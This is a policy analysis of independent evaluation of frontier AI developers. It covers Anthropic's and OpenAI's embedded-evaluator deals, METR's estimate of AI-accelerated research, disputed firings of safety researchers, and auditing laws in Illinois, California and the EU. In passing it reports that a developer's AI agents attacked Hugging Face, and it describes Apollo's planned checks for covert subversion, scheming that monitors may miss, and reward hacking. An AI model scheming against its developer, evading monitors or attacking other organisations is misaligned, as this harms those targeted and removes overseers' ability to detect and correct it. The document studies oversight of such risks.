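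SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. For now, Anthropic chooses the document and can stop SecureBio from publishing unwelcome findings about it, so the review can reflect SecureBio's priorities only where they fit into that chapter.

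Accenture was the first company that Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The plans include evaluating models, attacking them and testing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's own four conditions for evaluating leading models are expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence. Accenture may well have the expertise, but it sells services alongside Anthropic and so has obvious reasons not to embarrass it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers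 they assess.

Anthropic acknowledges that the field hasn't settled on standards for access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which would bring an unusual perspective because it was attacked by another developer's agents.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Their first assessments will focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use.

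Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, which here means covertly working against the developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Demanding tests and red teaming don't bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning that leads to it.

The last claim is important because if monitors often miss a model's scheming, a clean record in tests or internal use may only mean that nobody noticed it. Apollo plans to publish one report on training and a later one on the other three claims, so readers of the first report won't yet know how far to trust the model's visible reasoning.

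In the first stage, Apollo will get code, data and records of training runs that show the model's reasoning and rewards where these are available, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News reports that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo will often have trouble telling whether OpenAI is withholding a file for security reasons or because it is embarrassing.

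Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in March. Apollo could check the monitoring records and report the gap if it found one. If it had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say in whether Apollo can publish some of the most useful evidence an on-site evaluator can collect.

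METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can change its searches and experiments as it goes. The agreement covers only that run, so METR would need a new one to check whether a smaller model also showed a worrying behaviour it had found there. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

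Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It can use some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, which should help it find behaviour that OpenAI's tests miss. It can also ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI will decide on each request, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. In January 2026, no leading developer was known to give external evaluators more than 20 business days. Transluce will have longer than that, even though its six weeks include Christmas and New Year.

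OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can appeal decisions about access or redactions, first to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly.

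The main weakness of Transluce's terms is that it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If OpenAI's tests missed a serious fault in that model but worked well on released ones, the committee would learn about the fault but the public would not. This exclusion is awkward because internal use is one of the main reasons for having evaluators on site.

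Goodfire, by contrast, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers debug models. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may improve OpenAI's models considerably, but a team whose main readers are the developer's own researchers will naturally study what those researchers want to know.

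### Access short of an employee's

In September, after Anthropic made a similar commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow in scope, that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks staff conversations matter because "they help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive. An employee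 with a complaint about OpenAI's managers would probably not want OpenAI involved from the start. The day before Anthropic announced its terms in October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed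 in September.

Some limits are justified. Developers worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR is working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A log of staff conversations would also contain much that is unrelated to safety. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman promised, since Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it gave METR wider access a month earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but seems right to conclude that it doesn't meet the pledge. It might still do so later, because OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

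### The dismissal of three researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shortly before the programme began may have made its staff more cautious about talking to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. Press reports did not identify the information or the organisation.

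The three researchers say OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had done it. In an open letter, the three said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it for work between companies on keeping AI models monitorable. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports their fear that OpenAI's statements about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

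OpenAI disputes this. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

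Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI may have good reasons not to say, since describing a leak can make it worse. Both accounts could be partly true, because a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. Whoever was at fault, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably share less. A written list of forbidden subjects, like Anthropic's for METR, would make honest conversations much less risky for staff.

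### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best published example of what deep access can produce. METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating AI research at the company, because a sudden acceleration could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone was ready for them. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October.

Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as its own analyses and forecasts. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

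Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19 a year.

METR was confident that the acceleration in progress did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this estimate was very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution still came from assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

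In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model gave far higher estimates, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If an engineer writes code 12 times as fast but has to wait a week for a training run, the project may hardly speed up.

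Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises other weaknesses in METR's estimates. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster than it is. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of significant obstacles to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

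METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 times in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because its access let it include unreleased models. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty, but Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it still matters. Data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, he argues, and the internal models make that explanation hard to believe.

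### What Anthropic removed

Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, includes METR's admission that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. METR added a table of the key evidence showing what it could and couldn't discuss, but it struggled to describe some redactions without revealing what they hid.

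Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles, among other things. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence on this subject together, so other experts could have helped.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument about risk is plausible, but it would justify the same redactions as the commercial one, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

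These terms were much broader than the ones Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. McCandlish said that the assessment had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, which explains how Anthropic could commit to narrow redactions in October and publish a heavily redacted report in November without breaking that commitment. Anthropic could still have chosen to apply the narrower terms to the assessment.

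It isn't clear that the new terms would have kept the missing evidence from being redacted. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that redactions will cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Most data about the speed of research would seem to fall outside these categories. But Anthropic has also described information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and it would be surprising if the company had given up the right to redact what it considers a road map for its rivals. Either the categories are broader than the news reports suggest, or Anthropic has accepted a real risk to its business. The embedded team's first report on a commercially sensitive subject should help show which is true.

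The terms METR works under have varied widely within a single year. In June, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CNA, when METR and Redwood jointly reviewed OpenAI's internal systems that summer, they found several weaknesses but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose redactions independently. Compared with those terms, the right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified is a considerable improvement.

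Another solution is to give the full report to someone both the evaluator and the developer trust. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI's board committee receives the unredacted findings. The committee could notice if the published version was misleading, although it is not an ideal judge because it belongs to the company's own foundation. A second external evaluator with access to METR's evidence could have checked the Anthropic report in the same way.

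### Shared facts or a shared outlook

Working inside a developer should change what evaluators believe about a model. They might learn, for example, that a fault is rarer than they had feared, or that one of their tests would never find it. But they also risk starting to worry about the developer's losses instead of the public's, perhaps because they like their new colleagues or want to be invited back. Both changes would bring the two sides' testing priorities closer together, but only the change in beliefs about the model would be good for the public.

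METR's November report shows signs of both influences. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An evaluator that had adopted its host's point of view would probably have left that out. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a poorly designed staff survey, and after 11 weeks of close contact it was just as sceptical of the Slack polls. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the report, saying that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks.

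However, the main finding also suited Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it is improving its products twice as fast as before. Its chief executive had recently called on the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports his argument. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its view moved towards Anthropic's during the assessment. The most likely reason is that the internal data persuaded the team. But Anthropic redacted most of the data that others would need to check this, which protects its secrets but also makes it harder to tell whether METR remained independent.

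The evidence that Anthropic's priorities moved towards METR's is weaker. In its May review, METR said that the company's argument about automated research had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration. By November, Anthropic had opened its records so that METR could measure any acceleration, and had promised to publish its own analysis within weeks. This comes closest to a developer taking up an evaluator's question. But McCandlish says that the process began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating, so the company might have asked the same question without METR's criticism.

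OpenAI's programme is less likely to change what the company worries about, because OpenAI picked the four assessors and all of them are starting with alignment and safeguards. The assessors may teach OpenAI better ways to look for scheming, but they are much less likely to persuade it to test for bias in hiring, which is outside the agreed work. METR's assessment is the most promising exception, since METR can look for failures that OpenAI hasn't thought of, though only within one run.

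Transluce's list of refused requests could be as informative as its findings. If OpenAI refuses a request and Transluce explains what it would have tested, readers can examine a specific disagreement.

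## Money, legal protection and law

To investigate something a developer would rather leave unexamined, an evaluator needs income that the developer can't cut off and some assurance that the developer won't sue it or close its account. To test anything beyond the public product, it also needs access, which the developer can usually refuse unless a contract or law requires the developer to grant it.

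### Who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". Developers have plenty of money, and they benefit from good tests. Illinois and California have passed laws that stop certain auditors from accepting fees that depend on their results, which removes the most obvious kind of financial pressure. But a developer can still hire a different evaluator the next year, and an evaluator with three equally paying customers would then lose a third of its income.

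METR avoids this problem by refusing payment, but developers give it free tokens, and a thorough test of an agent can use a huge number of them. A developer could influence METR's work by providing more tokens for some experiments than for others.

Philanthropic funders can pay for tests that have no customer, but these funders have their own priorities. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals until April 2025 for grants of about $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. One of its three funding areas was benchmarks for abilities of AI agents that could contribute to a global catastrophe, which would not have included a test for bias in hiring.

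Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but they have to serve their governments. In February 2026 NIST said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions about testing. The statement was about methods, so it's only weak evidence about which risks CAISI will choose to test for. Still, an institute with this mission will probably find it easier to justify testing a Chinese model for hacking ability than an American one for its environmental impact.

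Developers could also pool their money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to set up and initially finance. If somebody else decided who received the money, a developer could not withhold a fee to punish the author of a report it disliked. However, if the Forum controlled the grants, its member developers could agree to neglect a subject that embarrassed all of them, such as the pay of data workers. Compulsory fees and an independent body to distribute them would be safer. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its new AI law, although that money won't pay for audits.

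### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have started to set conditions of their own. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard, AEF-1, which calls for at least 20 business days of access. Few evaluators get that much. In their 2026 open letter, evaluators objected to an evaluator having other significant business with the developer that hosts it. Under that condition, Accenture would be a poor choice to evaluate Anthropic, because the two do significant business together.

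Neither document binds a developer. Disclosure has been harder to agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. One of its sources said the two sides were also discussing whether a developer's staff should watch embedded evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once.

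Both measures would help protect trade secrets. But an evaluator might hesitate to follow an awkward lead while one of the developer's staff is watching. In such a small field, a ban on working for two developers could also force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and readers would lose a reviewer with inside knowledge of both.

### Testing without an invitation

A researcher with an ordinary account can test a released model without asking permission, but the test may break the developer's rules. For example, to find out whether a chatbot will help a stalker, the researcher has to ask it for that help.

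In 2024, more than 200 AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a developer's promise not to punish research done in good faith. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that researchers feared legal action and account bans. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms often prohibited such research at the time. The companies enforced these terms to varying degrees, but the uncertainty could itself deter researchers. A promise not to sue isn't enough on its own, because a ban would also end any research that depended on the same account.

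Some developers have since made a limited promise of this kind through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that signed its safety chapter in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. Evaluators must meet conditions such as respecting users' confidential data and following the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. But the promise covers evaluators the developer has accepted under its own criteria, so it does little for an outside researcher with an ordinary user account. A developer's promise also can't bind public prosecutors or other companies.

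Researchers also need a way to report the flaws they find. In coordinated reporting, the researcher tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) points out that software security already has reporting channels, legal protections and rewards for people who find flaws, while general-purpose AI had nothing comparable. An AI flaw may require more coordination than a software flaw, because an attack that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models.

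The comparison with software has limits. Rumman Chowdhury told the workshop that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it hard to identify a harm, find its cause and fix it. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within a business day, but engineers can't change a single line of code to stop a model from marking down women's job applications. If developers build their reporting channels around security flaws, they may reject reports of social harms, which their own reporting already covers least.

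### Illinois: auditing the developer's plan

A law can require an outside review even when the developer doesn't want one. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law to do this for leading AI developers. The Illinois House had approved it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From January 2028, a company must hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

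The Act limits the risks in question. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
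- carried out a cyberattack, or acts equivalent to crimes such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Within those limits, the developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Suppose a developer plans in its framework to use a multiple-choice quiz to test whether a model can help with pathogens. An auditor could confirm that the developer gave the quiz and acted on the score, even if a biologist would consider the quiz useless. The auditor can recommend better ways to comply, but the Act doesn't require an independent test of the model.

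Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says it covers the whole Act, and Levi and colleagues agree. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says it covers only the section on frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini describes it as an audit of the framework requirements. On either reading, the audit does not cover bias or privacy problems unless they contribute to a catastrophe.

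The audit could still reveal a lot, because the auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. But the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking. The public and the state both receive a redacted report, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for the state to see the full version. The largest penalty, $3 million for a repeat violation, is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

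The Act also protects some employees who report dangers, but Latham & Watkins describe this protection as covering disclosures to the state or other authorities. An employee who took the same concern to METR might not be protected. Two of the researchers dismissed by OpenAI say they were in this situation.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the contents of the audit after hearing concerns from several parties, including Anthropic. Companies can offer useful advice about what is practical, but they have an interest in a narrow audit.

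### California, Europe and Washington

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, gives auditors more freedom. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to develop a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". Applicants must propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so an evaluator could propose to measure a risk that developers neglect. But developers don't have to hire these organisations, and those that do can choose one whose methods suit them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version in which a state commission would have written the standards, which would have made it harder for developers to choose an evaluator by its methods.

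Sen. McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. Developers may still have a reason to use it, because a court can consider an audit when someone claims that an AI system harmed them, although the audit doesn't settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These standards cover the auditors' conduct but not which risks they should examine.

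The EU's code goes further in naming risks. Signatories must assess four in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to things like public health and fundamental rights. Besides testing the model themselves for the risks they identify, they must normally have qualified outsiders test it. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly but can't find qualified evaluators. Unlike auditors in Illinois, evaluators under the code have to examine the model. Developers don't have to sign the code, and those that do still decide how much risk is acceptable.

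A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require very large developers to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. An auditor could then reject a useless test. Under a bill in the New York State Senate, an outside verifier would have the easier task of checking whether the developer complies with its own framework.

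| Measure | Status | Who decides which risks matter | What the outsider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The Act sets limits; the developer sets thresholds | Checks compliance and internal controls |
| California SB 813 | Law, with voluntary audits | The auditor proposes measures; the developer chooses the auditor | Assesses risks or internal controls |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Not covered | Joins a registry |
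| EU code | Voluntary to sign | The code names four; the developer looks for others | Tests the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | The bill covers catastrophic risks | Judges whether safety measures are adequate |
| New York bill | State bill | The developer's framework | Checks compliance with the framework |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | The developer | Assesses safety practices |

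The White House accord of September 2026 requires less of companies than any of the laws that mandate an audit. According to NPR, six companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC notes that questions about funding, access and reporting remain unanswered. OpenAI says its embedded pilots fulfil the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. A company could probably keep the pledge by hiring a friendly evaluator to examine its least controversial practice.

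### Who should have to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think this approach is a mistake. They argue that it lets companies carry on until an outsider proves that a model is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that their work is safe. Evaluators can't provide that proof, since the AI Security Institute itself says its tests aren't meant to designate any system as safe. The campaigners also think evaluation takes money and talented people away from the effort to pass stricter laws.

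Developers can usually release a model if an evaluator tests it for four days and finds no problems. Under a rule that required proof of safety, the same result would keep the model off the market, because four days of testing proves very little. Developers would then have a reason to offer evaluators more time and deeper access, since they would need convincing evidence before a launch, whereas today they may benefit from a shallow test.

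But this objection is to the legal default, and a stricter default would also need independent evidence. A company required to prove its model safe would write the proof itself, and someone else would have to check it. Drug companies, for example, run trials of their own products, but regulators review the results. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine AI laws in Europe, California and New York. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but its warning applies to strict and weak laws alike.

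The claim that evaluation crowds out legislation is harder to judge. Illinois could pass an audit requirement partly because people already knew how to do some of the auditing. But a legislature that has required audits may feel less pressure to pass anything stronger.

### The cost to small developers

A mandatory audit costs a small company proportionately more. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 20% at one earning $10 million. The price may also be high at first. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors in the short term, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack experience of formal audits.

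Audits also carry legal risk, and Cooley (2026) warns that their findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. Large companies can bear this risk more easily, but they object to audits too. Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), cited "significant practical and implementation concerns" in opposing a Massachusetts bill that would start annual audits in January 2027, a year earlier than in Illinois.

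Illinois deals with the problem by exempting developers below its revenue threshold from the audit, though they must still publish reports on their most powerful models and report serious incidents. California's law requires its agency to accept work done for similar rules elsewhere where practicable, which should save some companies from paying for the same audit twice.

The exemption could leave dangerous models unaudited, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up with wealthy investors and few customers could train a model as capable as a large company's and never face an audit. Pooled fees from the large developers could pay for an outside test of such a model, so the start-up wouldn't have to.
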